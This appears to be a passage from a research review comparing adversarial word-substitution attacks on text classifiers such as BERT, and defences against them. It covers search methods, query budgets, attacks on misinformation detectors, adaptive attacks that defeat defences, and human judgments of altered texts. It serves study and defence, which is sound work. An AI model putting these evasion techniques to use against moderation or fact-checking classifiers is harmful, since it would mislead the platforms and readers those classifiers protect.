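| PWWS | 21.0% | 73.6% | 58.2% | 37.6% | 86.2% | 73.4% |
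| Greedy | 20.6% | 78.6% | 59.4% | 38.4% | 87.6% | 74.2% |
| Beam of eight | 21.8% | 81.2% | 65.8% | 38.6% | 88.8% | 76.0% |
| Genetic | 21.8% | 80.0% | 65.6% | 39.0% | 88.6% | 76.0% |
| Particle swarm | 21.8% | 82.4% | 65.4% | 39.0% | 89.0% | 76.6% |

TextFooler's search method, which ranks words by deletion, succeeds on 17.0%, 53.6% or 54.0% of the texts against BERT, depending only on the search space. The 17.0% is for the embedding space, where the same method succeeds on 36.2% against the LSTM. In that space, the best and worst of the seven search methods differ by less than five percentage points against BERT, or 24 of 500 reviews.

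The search method matters much more with HowNet, where success against BERT ranges from 48.8% to 82.4%. Yoo and colleagues describe the effect of the search method as modest, which fits the embedding space but not HowNet. HowNet seems to offer far more substitutes, since greedy search used 214 queries per successful attack with it and 35 in the embedding space. More substitutes give methods that compare many combinations of changes more room to outperform one that goes through the words once.

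Which search space works better depends on the search method. Against BERT, HowNet and WordNet are equally good with ranking by deletion, but HowNet is 15 points ahead with a beam of eight. An author who tested only one of these methods could conclude either that the two sources of synonyms are equally good or that HowNet is better.

Yoo and colleagues set all the thresholds to 0.9 because Morris and colleagues had found that high thresholds preserve meaning better. But 0.9 on BERTScore is not necessarily as strict as 0.9 on the Universal Sentence Encoder, and they did not have people rate the results. The higher success rates with HowNet and WordNet may therefore include more texts whose meaning has changed.

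The genetic search also looks less impressive in their experiments than it did when compared only with TextFooler's search. Beam search with a width of eight did at least as well as the genetic search in 14 of the 15 combinations of model, dataset and search space, and used fewer queries in 11. Particle swarm optimisation had a slightly higher success rate than the beam, by 1.2% on average, but needed about six times as many queries even after Yoo and colleagues left out one extreme case. Long texts require the most queries. Against BERT on Yelp in the embedding space, ranking by deletion succeeded on 33.7% of texts with 189 queries per success, the beam on 42.7% with 5,546, and the particle swarm on 47.2% with 20,279.

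*Benchmarking Search Algorithms for Generating NLP Adversarial Examples*, a TextAttack documentation page based on this work, advises against directly comparing TextAttack's ready-made attacks, because each keeps the constraints of its original paper.

### When strict constraints leave little to search

*Don't Search for a Search Method* explains why the search methods score so alike in the embedding space. At a word similarity of 0.9, the average word has only 0.72 substitutes, and even words with at least one substitute have an average of only 2.63. The sentence and part-of-speech constraints then remove some of these. A sophisticated search can't do much better than a simple one when most words have one substitute or none.

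The paper tested this with a method that picks words and their substitutes at random and goes through the text once. On MR, it fooled BERT on 11.5% of texts with about five queries each, while ranking by deletion fooled it on 17.0% with 30 queries. A version that kept picking at random and could change the same word more than once reached 17.3%.

Together, these experiments show what different constraints do to TextFooler's search method when it attacks BERT on MR with synonyms from the same kind of embedding:

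| Constraints | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, apart from using the 50 nearest words | 99.8% |
| TextFooler's own | 91.1% |
| Word similarity and BERTScore of at least 0.9, same part of speech | 17.0% |
| Word similarity of at least 0.9, sentence similarity of at least 0.98, grammar check | 10.6% |

The review samples differ in size, and the teams may have trained their copies of BERT separately, so small gaps mean little. But those differences can't plausibly explain a range of almost 90 points.

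*Don't Search for a Search Method* concludes that the constraints in this benchmark are too strict for useful research on search, while Morris and colleagues argue that constraints have to be about this strict for the altered texts to keep their meaning. Both can be right. If nearly every allowed text is easy to find, the success rate mainly measures how many allowed texts fool the victim model, which helps in judging the model's robustness but not in comparing search methods. Loosening the thresholds makes the search matter again, but it also lets in more altered texts that people would reject. Searching over paraphrases might avoid this trade-off, since a sentence usually has many more acceptable rewordings than single-word synonyms can provide.

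### Text length and the victim model

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, adjusted attacks so that each lowered the victim model's accuracy to about the same level, then compared the altered texts. They tested six attacks, including TextFooler and the word version of HotFlip, on three sentiment classifiers: a CNN, a BiLSTM (an LSTM that reads the text in both directions) and a BiLSTM that gives some words extra weight.

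Attacks that lowered accuracy by similar amounts differed greatly in how closely the altered texts resembled the originals. On short Yelp reviews, TextFooler, HotFlip and FGM each brought the weighted BiLSTM from 96.8% accuracy to between 72% and 76%. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 100, the altered texts scored 84.1 for TextFooler, 38.1 for HotFlip and −33.6 for FGM. FGM shifts the words' vectors and then takes the nearest real words, which tends to produce nonsense. Judged by accuracy alone, the three attacks would have seemed about equally good.

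Their results on text length are harder to interpret. They used Yelp reviews of up to 50 words, Yelp reviews of up to 200, and single sentences from film reviews. When HotFlip and TextFooler could change just one word, the weighted BiLSTM's accuracy fell by these amounts:

| Dataset | Average length in words | Training texts | Drop with TextFooler | Drop with HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 22 | 8,000 | 29 points | 49 points |
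| Short Yelp reviews | 34 | 407,000 | 10 points | 4 points |
| Longer Yelp reviews | 82 | 2 million | 4 points | 7 points |

TextFooler is the stronger attack on the short Yelp reviews, and HotFlip is stronger on the other two datasets. The film reviews are by far the easiest to attack, although they have the fewest words to change. But they also had the least training data, and Xu and colleagues suggest that film critics express opinions less directly than restaurant customers do. Because the film reviews differ from the others in length, training data and subject, the experiment can't show how much each contributes. To test length alone, one could compare full and shortened versions of the same reviews and train every classifier on the same number of them.

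Xu and colleagues also conclude that CNNs are more vulnerable than LSTMs. Their HotFlip results support this, since changing one word lowered the CNN's accuracy by about 13 points and that of the two BiLSTMs by about four. The TextFooler results showed the opposite. On the short Yelp reviews, the attack lowered the two BiLSTMs' accuracy to 73.6% and 70.8%, but the CNN's never fell below about 87% at any setting they tried. The ranking of victim models can therefore depend on the attack, and vice versa.

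When Xu and colleagues tried the altered texts from the three best attacks on BERT, which none of the attacks had targeted, TextFooler's were also the least effective. They looked through the texts and found that TextFooler changes a text just enough to move it across the original classifier's decision boundary, so another classifier with a slightly different boundary may not be fooled.

### How the query budget changes the ranking

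In their unlimited runs, Yoo and colleagues also recorded which attacks would have succeeded within smaller query budgets. On Yelp and MR, the ranked greedy methods led at first, and beam search overtook them as the budget grew. At the smallest budgets, a random order did better than ranking by deletion, which uses its first queries on the ranking. *BufferSearch* (2023) similarly found that its own attack had a success rate several times higher than TextFooler and PWWS under small budgets, but that the rates converged as the budget grew.

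The cost of ranking the words becomes prohibitive for long texts. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, gave every attack 50 queries per text. They chose this limit because they estimated that social media sites let a user post 10 to 100 times a day. Their own attack, TREPAT, asks a language model to rephrase parts of the text. Its full version breaks the rephrasings into small changes and searches for a combination that works, while the simple version uses the rephrasings whole. The others replace single words, with BeamAttack using a beam search. These are the shares of texts on which each attack changed BERT's decision:

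| Task | Average length in words | BERT-ATTACK | BERT-ATTACK, random order | BeamAttack | TREPAT, full | TREPAT, simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting propaganda | 24 | 34.6% | 34.6% | 24.0% | 38.7% | 56.3% |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 30.9% | 16.8% | 10.1% | 44.4% | 64.4% |
| Spotting rumours | 320 | 5.3% | 6.3% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 17.1% |
| Spotting hyperpartisan news | 709 | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 18.5% | 30.0% |

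BERT-ATTACK removes each word in turn to see which matter most. On a 709-word article, it runs out of queries before it can replace anything, so its success rate of zero is a result of the query budget and is not evidence about the quality of its substitutes. Trying the words in random order instead raises its success rate to 11.0%.

The simple version of TREPAT fools BERT most often on all four tasks, but it also changes the text the most. The experiment used BODEGA, a framework introduced in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) that sets no minimum similarity between the original and altered text. BODEGA gives each failed attack zero and each successful one the product of two similarity scores, one for meaning and one for spelling, then averages the results. On the propaganda sentences, the simple version scores only 0.156, the lowest of the five attacks,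 while BERT-ATTACK and the full version of TREPAT have the highest score, 0.231. This method avoids an arbitrary threshold, but the ranking still depends on which similarity measures are used and on the decision to multiply them.

Przybyła and colleagues then varied the query budget. Averaged over all tasks and victim models, both versions of TREPAT led with 10, 50 and 100 queries, but BeamAttack led with 250. They had given BeamAttack the lowest settings its inventors considered, and they write that further tuning might improve it under small budgets. A fair test therefore needs the same budget for every attack and a similar effort to adapt each attack to that budget.

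Their victim models included the two- and seven-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma, which were not reliably harder to fool than BERT. This is some evidence that the findings on BERT apply to larger models, but it is limited to classifiers of misinformation in English. The other controlled comparisons of word swaps also used English texts, and mostly BERT or older networks. Results could differ in a language with richer grammar, where a synonym may need a different ending or require changes to the surrounding words.

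*JevAdvBench* (2026), a benchmark for models trained to make calibrated decisions, measures how much a search improves on a single proposed change. On the same questions, a single change flipped 13.1% of the decisions and the full search flipped 43.2%. Attacks that finished within 24 queries, about one round of search, flipped 29.0%, so roughly half of the gain came in the first round. The full search had more queries, more candidates to choose from and feedback from the model, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

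### New attacks in 2026

Comparing a new attack fairly with an old one is not difficult. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) compared its new search method with four earlier ones, each time using the earlier attack's search space. Later papers have not always done this.

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) compares a new genetic attack, GAversary, with two older word-replacement attacks, BAE and A2T, on the same datasets and models. On MR, GAversary lowered a CNN's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE lowered it to 27.6% and A2T to 44.3%. But GAversary has no constraints on meaning or part of speech, and it changed 21.4% of the words, compared with 12.9% for BAE and 13.7% for A2T. In one review, "figures from the real-life story" became "numerals from the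 real-life story".

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that GAversary's higher success comes with more changes to the text. Their experiment can't show how much of the lead comes from the genetic search, but running GAversary with BAE's constraints would. The paper also gives the genetic population size as 60 in one place and 20 in another, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to check the code.

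Their timings show that an attack's query count doesn't reliably indicate how long it takes to run. Against the CNN, GAversary used about 92 queries per text and BAE about 59, yet GAversary took 66 seconds on a sample of MR and BAE took 666. An attack also has to find and check its substitutes, which can take longer than querying a small victim model.

In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train their attack on the victim model's responses before using it. On SNLI, it reduced BERT's accuracy to 2.0% with an average of 13 queries per text, while TextFooler reduced it to 4.0% with 60. Four other attacks reduced it to 1.3% but needed 1,000 queries each. Chen and colleagues warn that these four results are not directly comparable with theirs, because those attacks see only the predicted label and have much larger query budgets.

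The comparison with TextFooler isn't made under equal conditions either. The count of 13 queries excludes those used in training, which Chen and colleagues consider a minor burden. RL-ATTACK also has no grammar constraint and is not limited to synonyms. In one example, it made BERT give the wrong label by replacing the full stop after "those people" with a "g", producing "those peopleg".

Chen and colleagues included one well-controlled comparison, between RL-ATTACK and an untrained version of it. Training the attack lowered BERT's accuracy under attack from 5.7% to 2.0% on SNLI, from 3.0% to 0.9% on one MNLI test set, and from 2.1% to 0.8% on the other. TextFooler left accuracy at 9.6% and 8.3% on those two MNLI sets, so RL-ATTACK had most of its lead there before training. That part of the lead probably comes from the changes RL-ATTACK is allowed to make.

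## Defences tested against the same attacks

A defence looks stronger when it is tested against weak attacks, and an attack looks stronger when its constraints are loose, so a fair comparison of defences has to run the same attacks with the same settings against all of them. Li and colleagues did this in 2021 for eleven defences, including their own, and Wang and Lin published a broader comparison in January 2025.

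### Four limits on the attacks

Earlier papers on defences had used differing attack settings, and most had tested a defence against very few attacks. Li and colleagues applied four limits to every attack:

| Limit | Value | How they chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum similarity between original and altered text | 0.84 on the Universal Sentence Encoder | followed earlier work on TextFooler |
| Maximum substitutes per word | 50 | raised the number until accuracy under attack almost stopped falling |
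| Maximum share of words changed | 30% on AG News, 10% on IMDB | used the same procedure, with a lower limit for the longer texts |
| Maximum queries | 50 for each word of the text | allowed a greedy search to test every substitute for every word once |

For the second and third limits, they ran five greedy attacks on an undefended BERT and varied one limit at a time. The 10% limit allows about 21 changes in an average IMDB review, and the 30% limit allows about 13 in an average news item.

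Limits chosen this way keep the attacks close to full strength, but they don't show whether a reader would accept the altered texts. Morris and colleagues had based their thresholds on human ratings, which left the attacks far weaker.

The query limit also affected which attacks were tested. Li and colleagues left out the genetic and particle swarm searches because they were slow and did poorly within the limit. The main results cover TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack, which all search greedily. The limit probably had little effect on these three. Against undefended BERT, for example, TextFooler used an average of 317 queries per news item, well below the limit of about 2,200.

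### Hiding the attacker's synonyms from the defender

Some defences need a list of synonyms in advance. SAFER, a certified defence, makes many copies of a text with randomly chosen synonyms and combines the model's outputs for them. DNE and ASCC train the model on mixtures of a word's vector and the vectors of its synonyms. In the papers that introduced them, all three defences used the same synonyms as the attack.

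Li and colleagues ruled this out because a defender can't dictate which synonyms an attacker will choose. They built the attacker's synonym list from one word embedding and the defender's from another. Still, about 70% of the words on the defender's list also had an entry on the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms.

They then measured what the defences lost. These are the accuracies under attack on AG News, where undefended BERT scored 19.1% under TextFooler and 23.5% under TextBugger:

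| Defence | TextFooler, shared list | TextFooler, separate lists | TextBugger, shared list | TextBugger, separate lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% | 42.2% | 28.2% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% | 44.2% | 37.0% |

Under TextFooler, each defence lost more than half of its gain over undefended BERT. Published results that relied on a shared list are therefore weak evidence of how well a defence works against an attacker with a different list.

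SAFER's guarantee covers only substitutions from its own list, so the drop does not refute it. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that an attack breaks a defence only if it is of a kind the defence was meant to stop, but that failures against other attacks are still worth knowing about because they show how useful the defence would be in practice. RanMASK, the other certified defence in the main results, hides random words instead of swapping them, so it needs no synonym list.

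### An older defence with a larger search region

The table gives accuracy before and under attack for undefended BERT and eight of the eleven defences. Data augmentation means adding attacked texts to the training set.

| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
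| Data augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 39.4% | 93.2% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 42.4% | 90.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 92.3% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
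| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

The ranking of defences changes with the dataset and the attack. Data augmentation is second to FreeLB++ under TextFooler on AG News, but it is among the weakest defences on IMDB. It also requires the defender to know which attack to train on, an advantage that the separate synonym lists don't remove.

FreeLB++ is Li and colleagues' own variant of FreeLB, a form of adversarial training from 2020. FreeLB and the older PGD shift the vectors that represent the words, in whatever direction raises the model's error most, and train the model on the result:

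minimise over θ the average of max L(f_θ(X + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

X is the text as a set of word vectors, y is its correct label, and δ is the shift. L measures the error of the model f, with parameters θ. The search for the worst shift takes several steps of length α. Whenever the shift grows longer than ε, the method shrinks it back to length ε.

Li and colleagues removed this last rule. A shift that starts at zero can then be as long as tα after t steps, so the number of steps determines how far the search reaches. In a separate test on AG News, FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler was 30.5% with ε at 0.01, 36.1% at 0.1 and 45.8% with no limit. PGD's accuracy rose from 21.8% to 45.2%. Most of the improvement thus came from changing one setting in existing methods, and the result beat defences published after FreeLB.

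Accuracy under attack increased with more steps until it peaked at 30 for FreeLB++ and at 10 for the unrestricted PGD. Li and colleagues suggest that very large shifts produce training examples that no longer resemble the original text.

The larger search region did not help against every attack. Under BERT-Attack on AG News, FreeLB++ came seventh of the eleven defences, behind ordinary FreeLB. This matters because a real attacker can try several attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking, for each text, whether any of the attacks succeeds. Li and colleagues report each attack separately, but a defence can't protect more texts from all three attacks than from the most damaging one. On AG News, FreeLB++ can therefore protect at most 41.8% of texts from all three, and data augmentation at most 38.6%. On IMDB, the limits are 39.9% for FreeLB++ and 38.5% for SAFER. With 1,000 texts per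 test, sampling error could account for differences this small.

### Six datasets and four models

Wang and Lin thought that two datasets and defences from before 2021 were too narrow a basis for a benchmark. They used six datasets: SST-2 and MR for sentiment, MRPC for recognising paraphrases, SciTail for inference, and SIQA and CSQA for commonsense multiple-choice questions. Their four victim models were BERT, its relatives RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and the newer BGE-M3. They included only defences that need no synonym list and no particular model structure, which excluded SAFER, DNE and ASCC.

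They also attacked whole test sets instead of samples. The MR test set has only 1,066 sentences, so this barely reduces the sampling error compared with Li and colleagues' 1,000 texts. The larger benefit is that another team can attack exactly the same texts.

Three of the seven existing defences, PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT, shift word vectors during training. Flooding-X stops the training error from falling below a set level, and two kinds of label smoothing discourage full confidence in any label. TTSO divides the model's raw scores by 10 (the temperature) during training, before the model converts them into probabilities. This brings the probabilities closer together, so training pushes the raw scores further apart to compensate.

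These are BERT's accuracies under TextFooler on four of the datasets:

| Defence | SST-2 | MR | MRPC | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 44.5% |
| PGD | 8.7% | 12.9% | 9.9% | 50.2% |
| FreeLB | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 47.0% |
| TAVAT | 10.7% | 8.3% | 8.7% | 52.2% |
| Flooding-X | 11.6% | 5.4% | 7.5% | 49.6% |
| Label smoothing | 12.3% | 13.6% | 6.3% | 48.0% |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 15.5% | 11.1% | 6.0% | 50.8% |
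| TTSO | 41.6% | 35.3% | 41.6% | 52.0% |
| TTSO++ | 43.3% | 38.1% | 42.5% | 54.5% |

Clean accuracy stayed within two points of the undefended model's throughout. TTSO added at most about 10% to RoBERTa's training time, while PGD made training four to ten times as long.

The two temperature methods lead by more than 20 points on the first three datasets, but by much less elsewhere, and on SciTail TTSO does slightly worse than TAVAT. On the common-sense questions, Wang and Lin tested only RoBERTa and attacked it only with TextFooler. On SIQA, TTSO raised accuracy under attack from 58.0% to 59.2%, less than either kind of label smoothing did. TTSO++ raised it to 63.0%.

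TTSO++ is Wang and Lin's own variant, which raises the temperature when the model is uncertain:

T = 10 + 0.5 × H(p)

The entropy, H(p), measures how evenly the model spreads its probability across the labels. With two labels it can't exceed 0.69, so the temperature never rises above 10.35. Surprisingly, this small adjustment made a consistent difference. Across the four datasets in the table, TTSO++ beat TTSO by 0.2 to 4 points in all 24 combinations of dataset, attack and model for BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Training each version several times would show how much of that gap is reliable.

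In both comparisons, the researchers' own variant was among the winners. Researchers usually know best how to tune their own method, so this need not mean that either comparison was rigged. Li and colleagues tried many settings for FreeLB and PGD but used the original papers' settings for the other defences. Wang and Lin searched for good settings for label smoothing but used a toolkit's defaults for FreeLB. Those defaults allow only five steps of length 0.03, so the shift can move at most 0.15 from where it starts. FreeLB's poor results in the second comparison therefore don't contradict the success of FreeLB++ in the first. Wang and Lin did not test FreeLB++, so the two papers don't show which winner is better.

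The 2025 comparison used old attacks. Wang and Lin ran TextFooler and TextBugger with TextAttack's default settings, and explained that the toolkit has no attacks from 2021 or later. The newest attacks in OpenAttack, another widely used toolkit, are from 2020.

Wang and Lin left out generative language models partly because of their low clean accuracy. Llama3-8B reached at most 84.1% on MR and 78.5% on MRPC, compared with 85.6% and 84.4% for BERT. They also cited the amount of computing needed and the difficulty of separating a model's ability from the effect of the prompt. Clean accuracy isn't low for every generative model, though. They list a figure from another study in which ChatGPT-3.5, given five examples, scored 98% on SST-2, compared with 95.2% for Wang and Lin's best fine-tuned model.

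### When confidence scores mislead the search

TextFooler and similar attacks rely on the model's confidence scores. If those scores stop giving useful information, the attack can fail even though altered texts that fool the model still exist.

Li and colleagues found this effect in SAFER, which runs the model on many copies of a text and either averages the scores or lets each copy vote for a label. On AG News, accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8% with averaging and 78.6% with voting. When nearly all the copies agree, the vote stays close to unanimous whichever word the attacker changes, so the attacker can't tell which changes help. Li and colleagues think voting may help in practice, but they used averaging for their main results because nobody had an effective attack on voting. They recommend that other researchers do the same.

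Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed that a single model can produce the same effect. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is correct on about 80% of the texts to which it gives 80% confidence. They disturbed this match by changing the temperature of a model they had already trained:

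P(c | x; T) = exp(l_c / T) / Σ_i exp(l_i / T)

l_c is the raw score for label c, and the sum runs over all the labels. Suppose a classifier gives a review a raw score of 4 for positive and 1 for negative. With T at 1, its confidence in "positive" is 95.3%. If deleting an important word narrows the gap between the scores from 3 to 2, the confidence falls to 88.1%. If deleting an unimportant word narrows it only to 2.9, the confidence is 94.8%. The attacker can easily see which word matters more.

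With T at 0.05, the three gaps become 60, 40 and 58. All three confidences are so close to 100% that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds them to exactly 100%, and the two words look equally unimportant. A very high temperature causes a similar problem, because it pushes every confidence towards 50%.

Raina and colleagues compared TextFooler's ranking of the words in each text for a normal model and an overconfident version of it. The average rank correlation was only 0.29, where 1 would mean an identical order. In exact arithmetic, changing the temperature can't reorder the words when there are only two labels, so rounding probably explains much of the disagreement.

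Changing the temperature never changes the model's answer, because dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change which score is largest. Yet on AG News, making DeBERTa overconfident raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 84.8%.

#### A test for the illusion

Raina and colleagues' test removes the distortion before the attack begins:

1. Find the temperature at which the model's confidence best fits the correct labels on a separate set of unaltered texts.
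2. Run the attack on a copy of the model with that temperature.
3. Give the altered texts to the original model and measure its accuracy on them.

The copy and the original always give the same answer, so any text that fools the copy also fools the original. Raina and colleagues found that a slower version worked better for badly underconfident models. It searches directly for the temperature that makes the attack most successful.

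These are DeBERTa's accuracies under TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes, the same film-review data that Wang and Lin call MR:

| Training or change | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Same model, made overconfident | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary training with equal-sized updates | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training | 56.5% | 18.4% |
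| PGD | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| FreeLB | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Training at a temperature of 200 | 56.6% | 26.8% |

The third and fourth rows show that the illusion can arise by accident. DDi-AT rescales every training update to the same size, and Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to that step. Ordinary training with the same step also produced overconfidence. PGD and FreeLB kept their small gains, so the illusion is not a general effect of adversarial training.

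The last row is directly relevant to Wang and Lin's results, because TTSO is Raina and colleagues' high-temperature training. Without the test, TTSO seemed to add 39 points to DeBERTa's accuracy under attack, but with the test the gain was only 9 points. The gain also depended on the dataset. On the full AG News training set, a training temperature of 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5% after correction for calibration.

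Wang and Lin cite this work and credit TTSO with counteracting the illusion, but they don't describe correcting for it in their own tests. On MR, their TTSO version of DeBERTa scored 47.8% under TextFooler, 38 points more than the undefended model. Raina and colleagues used the same training temperature of 10 and measured 23.2% after correction, about 4 points above their baseline. Much of TTSO's lead in the 2025 comparison is therefore probably an illusion.

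The exact share can't be worked out from the two papers, because their undefended models don't match either. TextFooler left BERT with 3.9% accuracy on MR in Wang and Lin's tests and 21.0% in Raina and colleagues', although both used TextAttack's default settings and their clean accuracies differed by only half a point. Jin and colleagues originally reported 11.5%. The 17-point gap between the first two results is larger than the gain that most defences in the 2025 comparison achieved on MR.

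### Attacks designed for the defence

Correcting the temperature is a simple adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Carlini and colleagues consider such attacks the most important part of testing any new defence, and they call tests with non-adaptive attacks alone "of very limited utility". Researchers have tuned existing attacks against existing models, so an attack's failure against a new design may only mean that it doesn't suit that design.

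They also hold that testers should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, as cryptographers do when they publish an algorithm and keep only the key secret. A defence may still rely on fresh random choices that the attacker can't predict, but it shouldn't depend on its design staying secret.

Their guidance is mainly about image classifiers, but several of its checks also apply to text. Giving the attacker a larger budget should raise the success rate, and with large enough changes the model should do no better than guessing. Testers should also try attacks that use only the predicted label, because distorted confidence scores can't mislead them, and altered inputs made for a similar undefended model. If these attacks succeed more often than attacks with fuller access to the model, the defence is probably interfering with the search those attacks rely on.

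A defence can pass one of these checks and fail another. When Raina and colleagues tested the DDi-AT model on texts that TextFooler had made for an ordinary model, it classified 52.5% of them correctly. Its accuracy fell to 18.4% only with the temperature correction, which addressed the cause of its apparent robustness.

Some text papers do test defences against attackers who know about them. *Enhancing Model Robustness By Incorporating Adversarial Knowledge Into Semantic Representation* (2021) found that correcting spelling before classification gave almost no protection once the attacker knew about it, because the attacker could also fool the spelling corrector. The paper's own defence, AdvGraph, gave better protection.

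*Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest* (2022) tests its defence, Sample Shielding, against attackers who don't know about it and attackers who include it in their own copy of the classifier. The attacker has a private copy in both cases because a website could easily notice and block someone who submitted many slightly different versions of the same text. The risk of being blocked is a reasonable objection to tests that allow thousands of queries, but it doesn't justify assuming that the attacker is unaware of the defence.

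Adaptive tests are especially important for defences that aim to confuse the attacker's search. *SHIELD* (2020) varies the scores it returns from one query to the next, so that the search settles on a less damaging change. Carlini and colleagues advise attackers to average over any randomness in a defence, and testers to check that attacks succeed when the random choices are held fixed.

Adaptive attacks also make defences harder to compare, because each defence needs a different attack, and the attack's strength depends on its designer's skill and effort. A defence that survives a careless adaptive attack may look better than one that a determined researcher has broken. Running the same fixed attacks on every defence at least provides a common minimum test, and adaptive attacks can then be used to check whether the gains in robustness that remain are real.

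### Comparisons since January 2025

Wang and Lin followed up with four co-authors in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*. Wang and colleagues used eight datasets to test a new defence, PURE, against a range of older ones, and reported that it was the most robust on most tasks. PURE removes from each text's word vectors the direction that dominates them:

X ← X − (Xv₁)v₁ᵀ

Each row of X is the vector for one word or word fragment, and v₁ is the dominant direction. More evenly spread vectors are meant to give an attacker fewer weak spots. PURE finds v₁ with a fast method that makes random choices, so Carlini and colleagues' advice to repeat the attacks with those choices fixed would apply here too.

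Other recent papers each report their own comparison:

- *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* compares its defence with eleven others on BERT, but with only four on its two older kinds of network.
- *DiffuseDef* adds a step that removes noise from the model's internal representation of a text, and reports better results than existing defences.
- *Defensive Dual Masking for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2026) hides suspicious words before classification, and reports the best results on four datasets and four attacks.
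- *RTD-Guard* (2026) detects altered texts. Its tests use TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and a stricter version of TextFooler, all from 2020 or earlier.

Image researchers can compare many defences on a shared leaderboard, RobustBench, but no common test ranks these text defences against one another. Papers also use the same name for different measures. *S-GBT* (2026) reports "accuracy under attack" for 1,000 texts that the model had classified correctly beforehand, so every model starts at 100%. Li and colleagues also counted texts that the model had misclassified before the attack. Using the *S-GBT* definition would raise their figure for ASCC under TextFooler on IMDB from 19.4% to 22.2%. The figure for undefended BERT, which made fewer mistakes on unaltered reviews, would rise only from 10.3% to 11.2%.

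## What human readers make of adversarial texts

An attack should not count as a success if the altered text has a different correct label from the original, but automatic checks miss some of these cases. Finding them takes human readers, and attack papers have rarely used many. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reviewed fifteen attack papers and found that three used no readers and eight used between two and six.

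### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues then ran a much larger study. They used TextAttack to run nine word-based attacks on sentiment classifiers for IMDB, Yelp and MR, and kept texts of at most 50 words on which the attack had succeeded. Each of the 378 participants read five attacked texts mixed with five originals and labelled each one positive or negative. They also judged each text's grammar and clarity, and whether a computer had altered it.

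Human readers gave the correct label to 71.86% of the attacked texts and 88.78% of the originals, so they disagreed with the dataset's label about one time in nine even without an attack. In the table, FGA is a faster version of GeneticAttack, IGA is another genetic attack, and PSO combines particle swarm optimisation with substitutes from HowNet.

| Attack | Correct label | Significantly worse than originals | Judged computer-altered |
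|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | no | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | no | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | no | 61.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | no | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | yes | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | yes | 63.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | yes | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | yes | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | yes | 55.9% |
| All attacked texts | 71.9% | yes | 60.3% |
| Originals | 88.8% | | 21.4% |

BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE all use a language model to suggest words that fit the sentence, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) relied on a sentence-similarity threshold to reject antonyms. Readers did little better than guessing when they labelled BAE's and CLARE's texts, yet they found only FGA's texts less suspicious. A text can read smoothly after losing its original meaning, so checking its fluency doesn't show whether its label still holds.

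The participants knew that some of the texts had been through a computer program, so everyday readers would probably suspect fewer. Participants thought a computer had altered 87% of the attacked texts they rated "not clear", but only 26% of those they rated "very clear". On a scale from 1 to 4, attacked texts averaged 2.60 for clarity, against 3.44 for originals. When participants saw both versions side by side, they gave the attacked text an average of 2.11 out of 4 for preserving the meaning.

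In the same side-by-side comparison, participants found new grammar errors in 40.6% of the attacked texts, while the LanguageTool checker found errors in only 17.7%. The results for texts shown alone are harder to trust. According to the paper, participants were less suspicious of texts with grammar errors than of texts without them. But they were asked whether the text respects grammar rules, so "yes" meant no errors, and the analysis may have reversed the answers. That would also explain why BERT-Attack appears to have the fewest errors when its texts are shown alone and the most when they are shown beside the originals.

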